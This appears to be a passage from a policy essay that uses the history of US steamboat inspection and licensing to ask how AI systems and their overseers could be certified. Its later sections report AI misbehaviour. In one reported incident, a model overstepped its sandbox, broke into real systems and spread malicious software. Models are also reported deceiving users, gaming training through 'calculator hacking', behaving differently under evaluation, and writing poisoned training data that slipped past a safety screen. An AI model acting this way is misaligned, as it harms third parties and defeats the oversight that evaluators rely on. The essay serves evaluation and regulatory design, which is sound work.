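In 1856, according to Mashaw, federal inspectors examined 1,122 steamers and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers, or about five men for every boat. Mashaw gives no totals for rejections, but he reports that in the law's first months inspectors found relatively few defective boilers and refused, suspended or revoked relatively few licenses. This suggests that, at least at first, the law did not work mainly by keeping bad boilers and bad engineers off the water.

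These counts leave out a lot. An applicant who was not good enough for the job he wanted often got a license for a lower grade of work, which kept him out of the top jobs but did not count as a refusal. Inspectors warned owners about violations and reported only those who continued for prosecution, so the prosecution counts omit owners who fixed a fault after a warning. In 1857 the Board told inspectors to presume that anyone with a valid earlier license deserved a renewal, so most of the men in the yearly totals after that probably faced little risk of refusal.

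A low refusal rate doesn't show whether licensing kept out incompetent engineers. Suppose 100 incompetent engineers leave the trade because they expect to fail the examination, and the inspectors pass everyone who applies. The refusal rate is zero, yet licensing has removed 100 bad engineers. The rate would also be zero if the inspectors passed anybody who paid the fee, competent or not.

According to Marine Review's *Annual Report of Steamboat Inspection* (1914), inspectors in the year to June 1913 rejected 208 of 3,208 boiler plates, or 6.5 percent. They tested the eyesight of 7,670 license applicants and turned away 84, or 1.1 percent. These rates don't show which check was more useful, because nobody knows how many accidents the rejected plates or applicants would have caused.

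The behavior of people the law did not bind may be better evidence. The Board reported that owners of exempt steamers were asking for inspections, that some companies running exempt steamships would not hire unlicensed engineers, and that insurers were more willing to cover inspected boats. The Board had an interest in reporting this, but if it was right, people with their own money at stake thought both inspections and licenses were worth having.

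### The official death figures

In 1857 the government reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after, a fall of 80 percent. Mashaw points out that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the local inspectors did. If they had exaggerated as much before 1852, the true earlier figure would be about 800 and the fall about 60 percent.

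From the start, supporters of the law made comparisons that favored it. In an August 1853 letter, printed in Scientific American as *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer who had worked for the law's passage wrote that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January. He compared this with more than 500 people killed in the same months of 1852. But he counted only passengers in 1853 and "persons" in 1852, which would include the crew, who worked closest to the boilers.

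In its first annual report, the Board found that explosions were running at a fifth of their earlier rate, but declined to say whether the law or "fortuitous circumstances" had caused the drop. By 1862 it no longer had doubts. *Steamboat-Inspection Service* (Short, 1922) quotes its claim that the cause of almost every accident to a passenger steamer "can be readily traced to a violation" of the law or the Board's rules. This is weak evidence that the rules worked, because an inspector who searches a wreck for violations will often find one. The Board would also have needed to know how many boats had broken the same rule and arrived safely.

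### Explosions for each mile traveled

Langlois and colleagues produced much better figures for the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. One of them, David Denault, had checked newspaper and government reports of explosions against directories of steamboats and their losses. He had also updated other economists' estimates of traffic in person-miles, where one person-mile is one passenger or crew member traveling one mile. Multiplying their yearly rates by their traffic estimates gives the number of explosions and deaths in the periods around the two laws:

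| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1833–37 | 45 | 437 | 23 | 220 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 10 | 81 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 8.1 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 346 | 2.2 | 42 |

Between 1848–52 and 1853–57, the explosion rate fell by about 71 percent and the death rate by about 82 percent. The fall in explosions lasted, but the death rate more than doubled in 1858–60 because the average explosion killed 19 people instead of 8. An explosion's death toll depended heavily on how crowded the boat was, so a few bad accidents could change the death rate for years. Newspapers could also exaggerate a death toll more easily than they could invent an explosion. The number of explosions is therefore probably a better measure of the law's effect than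 the number of deaths.

The table also shows why a before-and-after comparison can't establish how much of the 71 percent fall was due to the 1852 law. Explosions per person-mile had already fallen by nearly four-fifths between the late 1820s and 1848–52. They fell by 56 percent between 1833–37 and 1839–43 alone, and the same comparison would credit that drop to the 1838 Act, which officials hardly enforced.

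### The regression

To allow for the long decline, Langlois and colleagues used regression, a method of estimating how much each of several factors contributes to a result. In simplified form, their equation was

log(explosion rate) = constant + a × year + b × log(age of boats) + c × log(people per boat) + d × law.

The last term equals 1 in each year from 1853 to 1860 and 0 in earlier years, so d measures how far the explosion rate from 1853 on was above or below what the trend, fleet age and crowding would predict.

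The estimate of d for explosions was −1.049. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means multiplying the predicted rate by e to the power −1.049, or 0.35, so there were about 65 percent fewer explosions per person-mile than predicted. For deaths the estimate was −1.755, or about 83 percent fewer. The published statistics imply wide 95 percent ranges of roughly 34 to 81 percent fewer explosions and 42 to 95 percent fewer deaths.

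The earlier finding that the 1838 law had no significant effect comes from the same method, so most of the 56 percent fall around that law looks like part of the longer decline. The law may still have had a small effect, since a study of 36 yearly figures could easily miss one.

They also tested whether the equation fit as well with the change placed in another year, as it might if safety had improved suddenly for a reason unrelated to the 1852 law. They found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850. Changes placed in 1854 and 1856 were significant, but less strongly than the one for the 1852 law. This makes it more likely that something important happened at about the time the law took effect.

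The equation's estimate for crowding is hard to believe. It implies that 10 percent more people on each boat would mean about 48 percent more explosions per person-mile, but extra passengers do not in themselves make boilers explode, and fuller boats need fewer boilers to carry the same number of people. The likely explanation is that boats grew larger and fuller over time, so the method could not easily separate the effect of crowding from the effect of time. An error there could also distort the estimate for the law, which is another reason not to treat 65 percent as precise.

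The researchers separately fitted the equation to the years before 1852 and projected it forward. At the projected rate, the actual traffic would have had about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but 47 happened. At those years' average of 12 deaths per explosion, the difference is about 1,000 lives. The actual rate was 77 percent below the projected rate in 1853 but only 42 percent below it in 1860. If the projected rate had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached the actual 1860 level about four years later.

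Mashaw, citing the study, writes that the Act merely accelerated an existing trend. This fits the numbers, but "merely" understates the benefit, because safer boats in 1864 would not have helped people who would have died in 1854.

### Two rules with one starting date

Even if the 1852 law caused all of the improvement, the regression cannot show which part of the law produced it. A variable for whether inspectors tested boilers under pressure and another for whether engineers needed licenses would both be 0 for every year up to 1852 and 1 for every year afterward, so no statistical method could separate their effects. The 65 percent reduction could have come entirely from the tests, entirely from the licenses, or equally from both, with each cutting the explosion rate by about 41 percent (0.59 × 0.59 is about 0.35).

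Congress also required steam gauges, fusible metal and a better water supply in the same law, so there are more than two effects to separate. Bernhardt reports that by 1855 the Treasury had also installed the Evans safety guard, the automatic alarm that Captain Haldeman had recommended, on hundreds of steamboats. The device apparently did not work well, but it arrived at the same time as these other changes. Glass water gauges and the doctor pump had spread just before 1852, and a steady trend line would not fully account for such rapid progress. Langlois and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out causes other than the law.

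They nevertheless give most of the credit to the hydrostatic test. Their data don't measure the tests separately, so this is a judgment rather than a finding. It is a reasonable guess, because the 1838 law had required no such test. But it doesn't fit well with the number of explosions at landings, where the main danger was low water in the boiler. A better pump or a more careful engineer could keep the water level up, but a cold pressure test done months earlier could not.

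Some evidence also suggests that pressure tests missed serious faults. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* describes an insurer's inspector who tapped a corroded boiler plate with a hammer and knocked a hole through it. His colleagues had found many similar cases in places where the law required a yearly inspection, which in practice meant only a pressure test. These were land boilers under state and city laws, and steamboat inspectors had to do more than test the pressure. Still, if steamboat inspections did save lives, examining boilers by eye and with a hammer may deserve some of the credit that Langlois and colleagues give to pressure tests.

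### Looking for boats under only one rule

Comparing boats that came under one rule before the other could separate the two effects, but licensing had only a small head start. The Board first met on October 27, 1852, and took until about November 2 to approve the license forms, and the new inspection rules began to apply in January. Two winter months are far too short to reveal a change in something that happened about 14 times a year.

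The 1852 Act exempted ferries, tugs and small canal boats. According to the engineer who wrote to Scientific American, the bill's drafters wanted to include them but doubted that the House would then pass it, given the opposition of "Mr. Vanderbilt and others". These vessels might have offered a better way to compare inspection with licensing if Congress had added the two at different times, but it added both in June 1864, in consecutive sections of *An Act to create an additional Supervising Inspector of Steamboats*. Two years later, *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives* put freight steamers under both requirements. Short records the same pattern for boats with gas or electric motors in 1897 and for large sailing vessels in 1898.

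Some boats stayed outside the system. A federal court explained in *The Bright Star* that the 1864 Act did not cover boats trading entirely within one state, and that the 1866 section on freight steamers did not change this. A historian could compare these boats with similar ones that crossed state lines, but the comparison would measure the combined effect of inspection and licensing. It might also understate that effect if, as the Board reported, owners of exempt boats were requesting inspections and hiring licensed engineers anyway.

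In 1871 Congress required licenses for captains and chief mates on boats whose boilers inspectors were already testing, which came closer to isolating the effect of licensing. If captains' orders had been causing many explosions, the explosion rate on those boats should have dropped. But the same Act also reorganized the inspection service and created more local boards, so a drop could not be attributed to the new licenses alone.

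Operators of small motorboats were eventually licensed even though their boats were hardly inspected. Marine Review reports that by 1913, on motorboats under 15 tons, inspectors could check only the safety equipment. Yet 9,410 of the 26,482 licenses they issued that year went to motorboat operators. But the license required no examination. Operators did not have to be able to read, and inspectors could not ask about their eyesight or their knowledge of the rules for passing other boats. A bad safety record for these boats would therefore show only that a license without an examination was no substitute for inspection.

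Other governments introduced inspection and licensing at different times. The New Brunswick General Assembly's *An Act in addition to an Act relating to Steam Navigation*, passed in April 1864, barred anyone from working as a steamboat engineer in the colony after August 1 without passing an examination. New Brunswick seems to have had steamboat inspectors already, so a fall in explosions after that August would suggest that licensing was responsible. The colony's fleet was probably too small to show this, since several years could pass without an explosion with or without licensing. Britain is a better candidate. Parliament required regular surveys of passenger steamers from 1846 but did not require certified engineers until an act of 1862. A study of British steamers over those years could test the effect of licensing alone, as Langlois and colleagues tested the effect of the 1852 law as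 a whole.

American records may also contain an answer, because inspectors in different districts applied the law differently. Short quotes a Treasury agent's 1855 complaint that there had been "no uniformity in the operation of the act". If inspectors in one city were stricter with boilers and those in another were stricter with engineers, some boats would have had a well-tested boiler and a poorly examined engineer, or the reverse. The Board's annual reports listed accidents by district, but a researcher would still have to trace where each boat got its certificate and where its engineer got his license, then do the same for boats that did not explode.

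Collisions and snags could also help show how much boiler tests mattered, because the tests could not prevent a boat from hitting another boat or a submerged tree. If those accidents declined as much as explosions did after 1852, the boiler tests would look less important, and licensing or a general improvement in how crews ran their boats would look more important. Langlois and colleagues counted only explosions, so their study does not allow this comparison.

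### How an AI regulator could avoid the problem

The European Union is on course to introduce two kinds of requirement at once, as Congress did in 1852. Its assessment and oversight rules for CV-sorting software and other listed uses both start in December 2027. If accidents become rarer in 2028, it will be hard to tell which requirement helped, or whether the models had improved.

To measure the effects of licensing overseers and certifying AI systems, a regulator would have to start counting accidents before it introduced either rule, preferably at least a year before. It would need records of use, a fixed definition of an accident, and a way of collecting reports that stayed the same after the rules began. Otherwise it could end up comparing newspaper stories with inspectors' reports, as the American government did in 1857. It would also need the date on which each system was certified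 and each overseer was licensed. And it should record the faults that developers fixed during an assessment and the applicants who withdrew or took a lesser license, because a count of formal refusals would miss them.

The regulator could then build the hospital experiment described earlier into the way it introduced the rules, by assigning 400 hospitals by lottery to four groups of 100:

| Group | First year | Second year | Third year |
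|---|---|---|---|
| A | Count errors only | Certified system | Both rules |
| B | Count errors only | Licensed overseer | Both rules |
| C | Count errors only | Both rules | Both rules |
| D | Count errors only | Neither rule | Both rules |

In the second year, comparing groups A and D would show what certification achieved, and comparing B and D would show what licensing achieved. Group C would show how much the second rule added once the first was in place. All four groups would be using AI in the same months, so a better model released that spring should help them about equally. Comparing groups over the same period matters more for AI than it did for steamboats, because models can improve so much in a year that a before-and-after comparison would mean very little.

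The method works for fairly common errors. If one letter in 10,000 contained a serious mistake and each group sent a million letters a year, group D would make about 100 serious mistakes. That number would typically vary by about 10 by chance, so the regulator would clearly see a drop to 50 if certification halved the mistakes. The regulator would learn almost nothing from the experiment about an accident that happened twice a year across all the hospitals.

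Leaving group D without either rule for a year might harm some patients, but regulators often cannot reach everyone at once. In the summer of 1853, Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that most steamboats in its district still did not meet requirements that should have been in full force since March. The inspectors said they had too few staff. Since some boats had to wait anyway, the inspectors could have drawn lots to decide the order and learned something from the delay.

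Where a lottery is impractical, the regulator could introduce the rules one at a time. It would make sense to begin with the certificate and require certified systems to log their errors and any corrections by the person in charge. Those logs would provide a baseline for judging the effect of licensing. This approach would not work well for the companies that train the most capable models, because there are too few of them and each new model differs too much from the last. If one accident with such a model could kill thousands of people, a government would be right to introduce both rules at once and accept that it may never know which helped.

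## Whether a test can show that a machine is safe or a person competent

Certificates and licenses are useful only if inspectors can recognize a dangerous boiler and examiners can recognize an incompetent engineer. In 1830 nobody could be sure of doing either, because people still disagreed about why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Witnesses had reported seeing a blue flame just before some explosions. Other people blamed electricity. An inspector who believed either theory would have had little reason to measure the thickness of the iron.

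### The Franklin Institute experiments

The explosion of the *Helen McGregor*, which killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, led the House of Representatives to order an investigation. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute to experiment on boilers. Langlois and colleagues write that historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of physics and chemistry at the University of Pennsylvania, led the experiments between 1831 and 1836. Bernhardt describes two small test boilers, one with a glass window that let Bache watch the water and steam inside. The Institute also set up full-sized boilers in a quarry outside Philadelphia, where it tried out safety devices and blew up test boilers.

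The committee in charge wanted to "turn the minds of ingenious men away from false hypotheses". Its experiments showed that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen in a boiler, and that a boiler could explode without a sudden jump in pressure. An investigator therefore did not need to find a surge to explain an explosion if the pressure had gradually risen above what the iron could hold.

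Bache's team also got results that contradicted a popular theory about low water. When the water level fell, the steam above could become much hotter than the water, and many people believed that fresh water pumped into this steam would flash into vapor and burst the boiler. The team found that the more water they injected, the further the pressure fell, presumably because the steam lost heat to the water.

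Red-hot metal was more dangerous. Walter Johnson, the investigation's principal chemist, put heated iron into water and found that about nine pounds of red-hot iron produced one pound of steam. According to Bernhardt, he calculated that water washing back over red-hot flues in a typical boiler could produce a pressure of 906 pounds per square inch. That is more than five times the pressure inspectors later used to test the standard boiler. Engineers were therefore right to fear low water, even if many had the wrong explanation.

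The results were slow to reach people working on the rivers. The Institute published its report in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of Edmund Burke's report on explosions, which included long extracts from the Institute's. Langlois and colleagues say that year was arguably a watershed in popular understanding of steam. Bernhardt is less impressed, because most engineers could not understand the Institute's report even when they had it. The wider printing could have taught boilermakers and officials a good deal without helping engineers.

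In 1831 Bache warned that opening a safety valve by hand "may be the very means of producing an explosion", because the sudden drop in pressure made the water foam up onto hot metal. Seven years later, Congress nevertheless ordered crews to open the valve at every stop.

### Faults that a cold pressure test could miss

By 1852 Congress had good reason to test the strength of boilers. If a standard boiler held 165 pounds in the yearly hydrostatic test, the inspector knew only that the cold iron would hold its working pressure of 110 pounds that day.

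He did not know how close the iron had come to breaking. Rearranging the formula for stress gives the thinnest plate that would survive a given pressure:

thickness = pressure × radius ÷ strength of the iron.

Assuming, as earlier, that the plate had a strength of roughly 50,000 pounds per square inch, a 42-inch boiler needed plate about 0.07 inch thick to survive the test. A quarter-inch plate could therefore lose more than two-thirds of its thickness to rust, and the boiler would still pass if its seams were sound. It would burst at its working pressure once the plate was down to about 0.046 inch. A boiler that had just passed might need to lose only another fortieth of an inch to rust before it exploded in ordinary use, and the next test was a year away.

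The test also left out heat. River water deposited a mineral crust, called scale, on the inside of the boiler. Scale kept the water from cooling the iron, so the plates above the fire could overheat and soften, but it did not weaken a cold boiler. Inspectors also could not learn anything about low water from the test, because they began by filling the boiler to the top.

The Hartford company's inspectors, who also looked at boilers and tapped them with hammers, found many of these faults. In February 1869 they examined 332 boilers, and Scientific American printed the results. The last column of the table below is a judgment based on how the pressure test worked.

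| Fault | Number found | Dangerous | Would a cold pressure test find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blistered or burned plates | 73 | 4 | Only if the plate leaked, bulged or broke |
| Scale | 45 | 0 | No |
| Corrosion and grooving | 32 | 4 | Only if very deep |
| Overloaded safety valves | 22 | 3 | No |
| Fractures | 21 | 3 | Often |
| Faulty or missing gauges | 21 | 8 | Not unless the inspector compared them with his own |

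The inspectors went inside only 84 of the boilers, so they probably missed some internal corrosion. They condemned four boilers as beyond repair.

Nearly half of the dangerous faults were in gauges and safety valves, which steamboat inspectors had to check separately. Hartford's president argued for careful internal examinations, citing the corroded boilers his staff kept finding where yearly tests were compulsory. He was selling a rival service, and his figures do not separate places with compulsory tests from those without, so they cannot show how much good the laws did. But he was right that a cold test could miss corrosion.

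### The Evans safety guard

An alarm that worked while the boiler was hot could have caught some of what the yearly test missed. In 1850 Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, perfected one that he called a safety guard. It held a metal alloy in a closed cup. When the boiler got too hot, the alloy softened and freed a moving part that set off the alarm, even if the engineer had noticed nothing. Captain Haldeman trusted it so much that he offered to stand over a set of boilers fitted with the guard and defy anyone to blow them up.

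Treasury officials liked the guard because they saw it as insurance against incompetent and negligent engineers. When the *Kate Kearney* exploded in February 1854 and killed 15 people, the local inspectors could only revoke the engineer's license. That April the Board of Supervising Inspectors adopted its rule that steam must not press directly on the alloy. John Lawrence Smith, the chemist who drafted the rule, was the Treasury Secretary's son-in-law. The rule did not name Evans, but his guard was the obvious way to comply.

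Many working engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". According to Bernhardt, they resented a device that took control of the boiler from them, and they feared that official backing for one patented invention would discourage their own. Local inspectors, who were mostly leading engineers, often agreed. The St. Louis inspectors formally protested to Washington. Among the western ports, only Pittsburgh and Cincinnati applied the rule as the Board intended.

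The engineers were right about the alloy, though they had an interest in the outcome. When the Washington Navy Yard tried to make it, the melting point varied by the equivalent of up to 40 pounds of steam pressure. On a boiler with a limit of 110 pounds, one alarm might go off at 90 and another not until 130. The Treasury then gave the job to James Booth, a chemist at the United States Mint, who had mixed success and came to doubt that Evans had ever been as accurate as he claimed.

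Booth at first thought that the government "should not sacrifice the care of an engineer" for an unreliable alloy. He changed his mind because he wanted every possible precaution against explosions, but his original concern was sound. Suppose an attentive engineer misses 5 of every 100 dangerous falls in the water level. Once he has an alarm that sounds in 80 of every 100 cases, he relaxes and misses 30 on his own. If his lapses are unrelated to the alarm's failures, 6 of the 100 now go unnoticed, so the boat is slightly more dangerous than before.

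Bernhardt uses the dispute to argue that expertise depends on institutions, money and ambition as well as on science, which is a fair account of how both sides behaved. But anyone with a furnace and a thermometer could have checked the alloy, and the Treasury put guards on hundreds of boats before it had a reliable supply. If it had first compared boats with and without the guard, it might have learned whether the engineers were protecting passengers or only their own independence. The engineers rebelled openly in 1859, and the guard was gone by the early 1860s.

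### What the engineers' examination measured

The inspectors' question about low water tested whether a man could handle the most feared emergency on the river, but it worked only if the inspector knew the right answer. Bernhardt reports that engineers at landings routinely dealt with overheated iron by opening the safety valve or pumping in cool water. According to Johnson's measurements, pumping water onto red-hot flues could be the worst thing to do, and letting the fire and iron cool first was safer. An inspector who had learned his trade the old way could have passed a candidate for giving a dangerous answer.

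Some safe practices did not depend on a correct theory. Langlois and colleagues find that steamboat men knew very well that low water was linked to explosions, although they did not understand why. An engineer who kept his flues covered with water because he feared hydrogen was as safe as one who had read Bache.

Examiners could not tell in an afternoon whether a man would keep checking the water at three in the morning. The assistant engineer of the *Grampus*, who fell asleep with the feed valve shut, might have answered every question correctly. Inspectors therefore asked about drinking habits and character, but a candidate could lie about his drinking, and his friends could exaggerate his good character.

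A historian might try to judge how well the examination worked by comparing the accident records of engineers whom the inspectors put in different classes. Even this would be difficult, because the best engineers probably got jobs on the largest boats, which had more boilers that could explode.

### How well AI evaluations predict behavior

A hospital that buys an AI system needs to know how often it will go wrong in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI examined how well tests before release can predict this. They compared forecasts for types of misbehavior, such as deceiving users about what the model had done, with what happened after release.

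One standard evaluation uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a type of misbehavior had become at least 1.5 times more or less common in real use, and the evaluation predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as well as tossing a coin. Another method takes real conversations with the previous model, removes its last reply and has the new model write a new one. This predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases.

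It was less good at predicting exact rates. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure, but one was about 20 times too low. Williams and colleagues expected calculator hacking, a way of gaming the model's training, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 types of misbehavior, their forecasts for that model were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. The main study also left out business customers and OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides little evidence about systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Even so, it is a much better kind of test, and the researchers fixed their main forecasts before looking at the results.

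Rare faults are hard to find by sampling. If a fault appears in 35 of every 100,000 replies, a tester would need about 8,500 randomly chosen replies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. More generally, if *n* independent tests turn up no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. After a thousand letters with no faults, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 bad letters a year at a hospital that sends a million.

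According to *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026), VentureBeat's surveys repeatedly find that 42 to 52 percent of companies that test before release had, in the past year, released an AI agent or feature that passed and later failed. The failure rate per feature may be lower. If a company releases 20 features that passed, and each has a 3 percent chance of failing later, the chance that at least one fails is 46 percent. The surveys do not show how many features passed and then worked.

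Anthropic reported a more serious failure of testing in September 2026. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises for Anthropic's Claude models and mistakenly left the exercises connected to the internet. In four incidents, models that had been told they had no internet access broke into real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public library of computer code, and 15 systems installed it.

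Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the surroundings were real. When it later built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. That rate probably overstates the danger in ordinary use, because the exercise was designed to provoke bad behavior. But the result shows that the testers had missed a fault that was easy to find once they knew what to test for, much as a pressure test could miss scale that a man inside the boiler would see at once.

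Anthropic also could not settle a choice between two versions of Mythos 5 by evaluating them. It had trained one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior fits what its developer intends, but the gap was no larger than the variation the company usually saw. Staff found that version more useful, so the company released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

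Models can also behave differently in tests than in use, but they don't always behave better when tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations.

A regulator could inspect the training data as well as the finished model, but that inspection can also miss problems. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude, when told to try, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned. The screen was only one of several defenses, and Claude had been able to practice against it. An honest developer would not do this, but certification also has to work on dishonest ones. Steamboat inspectors faced the same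 problem with forged iron stamps.

### The attempt to license software engineers

Licensing AI staff would require an examination, and the United States has tried to create one for a closely related job. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. No examination in the subject existed, so the state licensed people based on long experience and references.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. Critics within the ACM argued that the field had no agreed body of knowledge that was known to produce safe software, so anyone issuing licenses would be promising the public a competence that nobody could check. Applicants for an engineering license also usually had to take a general examination on subjects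 such as chemistry and thermodynamics, which few programmers needed.

Supporters went ahead without the ACM. The IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, published a guide to the field's body of knowledge in 2004. In 2013 the national council that writes engineering exams for the states introduced one in software engineering. Only 81 people took it the first five times it was offered, and the council gave it for the last time in April 2019.

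The small number of people who took the examination does not prove that it was bad. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products from licensing, and this exemption covers most programmers. Few of them therefore needed a license to get a job, unlike steamboat engineers after 1852. The American experiment mainly showed that few people will take an optional examination that employers do not ask for.

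The ACM's objection still matters for AI, because people who train models have even less settled knowledge for an examiner to test than programmers had in 1999. Anthropic calls the work of making models behave well "unsettled science". An examiner who had asked a candidate whether to keep the extra exercises in Mythos 5's training might have marked as correct the answer that the company now considers a mistake.

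Examiners have more to test in people who oversee AI for a deployer. These people should know how to limit what a system can reach, restore lost data, report a fault and switch the system off. Examiners can also test some of the work directly. They could plant errors in a batch of letters and count how many the nurse who checks them finds, much as inspectors examined pilots on the river.

A test of how well a reviewer catches planted errors needs to be long. If she finds 9 of 10, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. If she finds 90 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 82 to 95 percent. She may also be more alert during a test than at the end of a shift, so the hospital would learn more by planting occasional errors in her ordinary work and catching any she missed before the letters went out.

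### Boiler science in 1852 and AI science now

Nobody fully understood boiler explosions in 1852, but inspectors had an advantage that AI testers lack. A boiler that holds 165 pounds of pressure will also hold 110, at least while it is cold and in the same condition, so an inspector could test it at one high pressure and draw a conclusion about all lower pressures.

AI testers cannot assume that results under one set of conditions will hold under another. A model that refuses a hundred cleverly disguised requests for help with a crime may agree to a plainer one, and a model that does well on short tasks may go wrong after ten hours of work. This is probably part of why OpenAI learned so little about ordinary use from difficult prompts. Testers have to sample the conditions in which people will use the system.

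AI testers have some advantages over Bache. He could burst each boiler only once, whereas OpenAI could rerun huge numbers of conversations. Its researchers could also publish their methods to the whole field at once, while the Franklin Institute's findings took 13 years to get a large printing. But Bache's 1836 results about steam were still true in 1852, whereas a failure rate measured on one AI model may be wrong for the next one a few months later.

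The gap is smaller for the people who run the machines. A steamboat engineer could work safely by following a few rules, such as keeping the flues covered, even if he had the theory wrong. Overseers of AI have some similar rules, such as not letting an agent delete live data without a person's approval. An examiner can test whether they know the rules, but there is little evidence yet on how many accidents each rule prevents.

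No AI tester today could honestly swear the oath that steamboat inspectors swore when they certified a boat. At most, a tester could certify the failure rate of one version of a system in one kind of use, and state the sample size.

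## How the rules were enforced and who controlled the inspectors

The 1838 Act gave inspectors little reason to fail a boiler, even if they knew how to test one. A steamboat's owner or captain asked a federal district judge to appoint a competent inspector, but the Act did not define competence. Inspectors drew no salary. The owner paid them five dollars for inspecting the hull and five for the boilers, so they earned money only when an owner hired them.

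Edmund Burke collected complaints about this arrangement for his 1848 report, which Mashaw summarizes. Many judges lived far from the ports and knew little about the men who applied. The same man could inspect both the hull and the boilers, although almost nobody understood both. A captain worried about his boilers could therefore look for an inspector who knew only about hulls. Boats also passed through many districts, so a captain could get his certificate in whichever port had the most lenient inspector.

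A single $5 inspection fee was hardly enough to corrupt an inspector, but the fees added up. The Act required one hull inspection and two boiler inspections a year, so each boat brought in $15 annually. If two inspectors split a port's 100 boats evenly, each earns $750 a year. If one starts rejecting bad boilers and half his customers switch to the other, he loses $375 a year, and the other inspector certifies the bad boilers anyway.

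Congress offered informers half of any fine under the Act, including the $500 fine for running without a certificate. That gave people a reason to report a boat with no certificate, but not one with a worthless certificate. Burke's sources thought inspection had become little more than a useless tax.

### The repairs of 1852

In 1852 Congress gave local inspectors salaries of $200 to $2,000, depending on how much work it expected in their districts. Owners' fees now went to the Treasury. According to Short, the government paid the salaries out of those fees until 1886, so boat owners still funded the inspectors as a group. But an inspector no longer lost income by rejecting a boat, and one who took a private payment faced punishment and the loss of his office.

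Owners also lost the power to choose their inspectors. In each district the customs collector, the federal judge and the supervising inspector together picked one inspector for hulls and another for boilers. The Secretary of the Treasury had to approve them and could remove them for neglect. Owners were also banned from taking a rejected boat to another port to seek approval there. Some districts licensed pilots more easily than others, so in August 1853 the Board of Supervising Inspectors began requiring each pilot to get approval from every local board along his route.

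Finding inspectors with no ties to the business was harder, since most people who understood steamboats had worked on them. John Shallcross, the Board's first president, had been a steamboat captain and had inspected hulls for insurers in Memphis. William Burnett, the supervising inspector in Boston, apparently held a patent on an arrangement of fusible plugs, which inspectors had to require. A grand jury had also indicted him for manslaughter after fifteen people drowned in the 1845 wreck of the *Swallow*, which had been racing on the Hudson, but he was later acquitted. The Act barred inspectors from cases in which they had a personal interest, but it could not remove their past ties to the business.

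Better incentives also did not give inspectors the means to do their work. In July 1853, Scientific American accused the inspectors in its district of being "too free and easy" with owners. Their chief, Charles Copeland, replied that other officials had failed to supply proper instruments. That same year, the Board complained that some ports paid too little to attract or keep competent inspectors.

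Mashaw believes the 1852 Act was the first federal law to require written reasons for an administrative decision. The supervising inspector heard any appeal afresh, instead of only checking whether the local board had made a mistake. This protected people from unfair inspectors, but a passenger who thought the inspectors had been too lenient had no similar right of appeal.

### Quick suspensions and slow prosecutions

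In March 1853, the Baltimore *Sun* reported what it called the first disciplinary decision under the new law. The steamers *Fall City* and *Pittsburgh* had collided in fog on the Ohio, and the Cincinnati inspectors took sworn evidence. The crews had struggled to avoid the collision, but the pilots had not consistently rung their bells and blown their whistles at least every two minutes, as the Board's rules required. The inspectors suspended the pilots' licenses, though only briefly because the rules were so new, and warned that they would be stricter in future.

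The jury in Captain Farnham's trial had to decide whether a closed valve had caused the deaths on the *Reindeer*, but the Cincinnati inspectors apparently had to find only that the pilots had broken a rule. Licensing was therefore useful against dangerous habits that had not yet killed anyone, whereas a manslaughter charge required a death.

By May 29, 1858, two weeks after *Scientific American* asked what the inspectors would do about the *Ocean Spray* disaster, they had revoked the engineer's license, the only one they could revoke. Manslaughter proceedings based on their report had also begun against the engineer and against the captain and mate, whom the inspectors could not discipline themselves.

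Such cases depended on the U.S. Attorneys, the federal prosecutors in each district. In 1859 the Board complained that these prosecutors were slow to act on violations, and Mashaw finds few reported court cases from this period.

| Sanction under the 1852 Act | Who decided | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending or revoking a license | Local inspectors | Captains and owners had no license to lose |
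| Refusing a certificate | Local inspectors | Faults could develop after the inspection |
| Fine | Federal court | A prosecutor had to bring the case |
| Prison for manslaughter | Jury | Juries were reluctant to convict |

Cases moved quickly, but the same two officials investigated an accident, judged the engineer or pilot and decided his punishment. The Act let them summon witnesses but set out almost no procedure for a hearing, and the Board added very little. The Board reported that local inspectors gave people ample notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. If so, they did this largely by custom.

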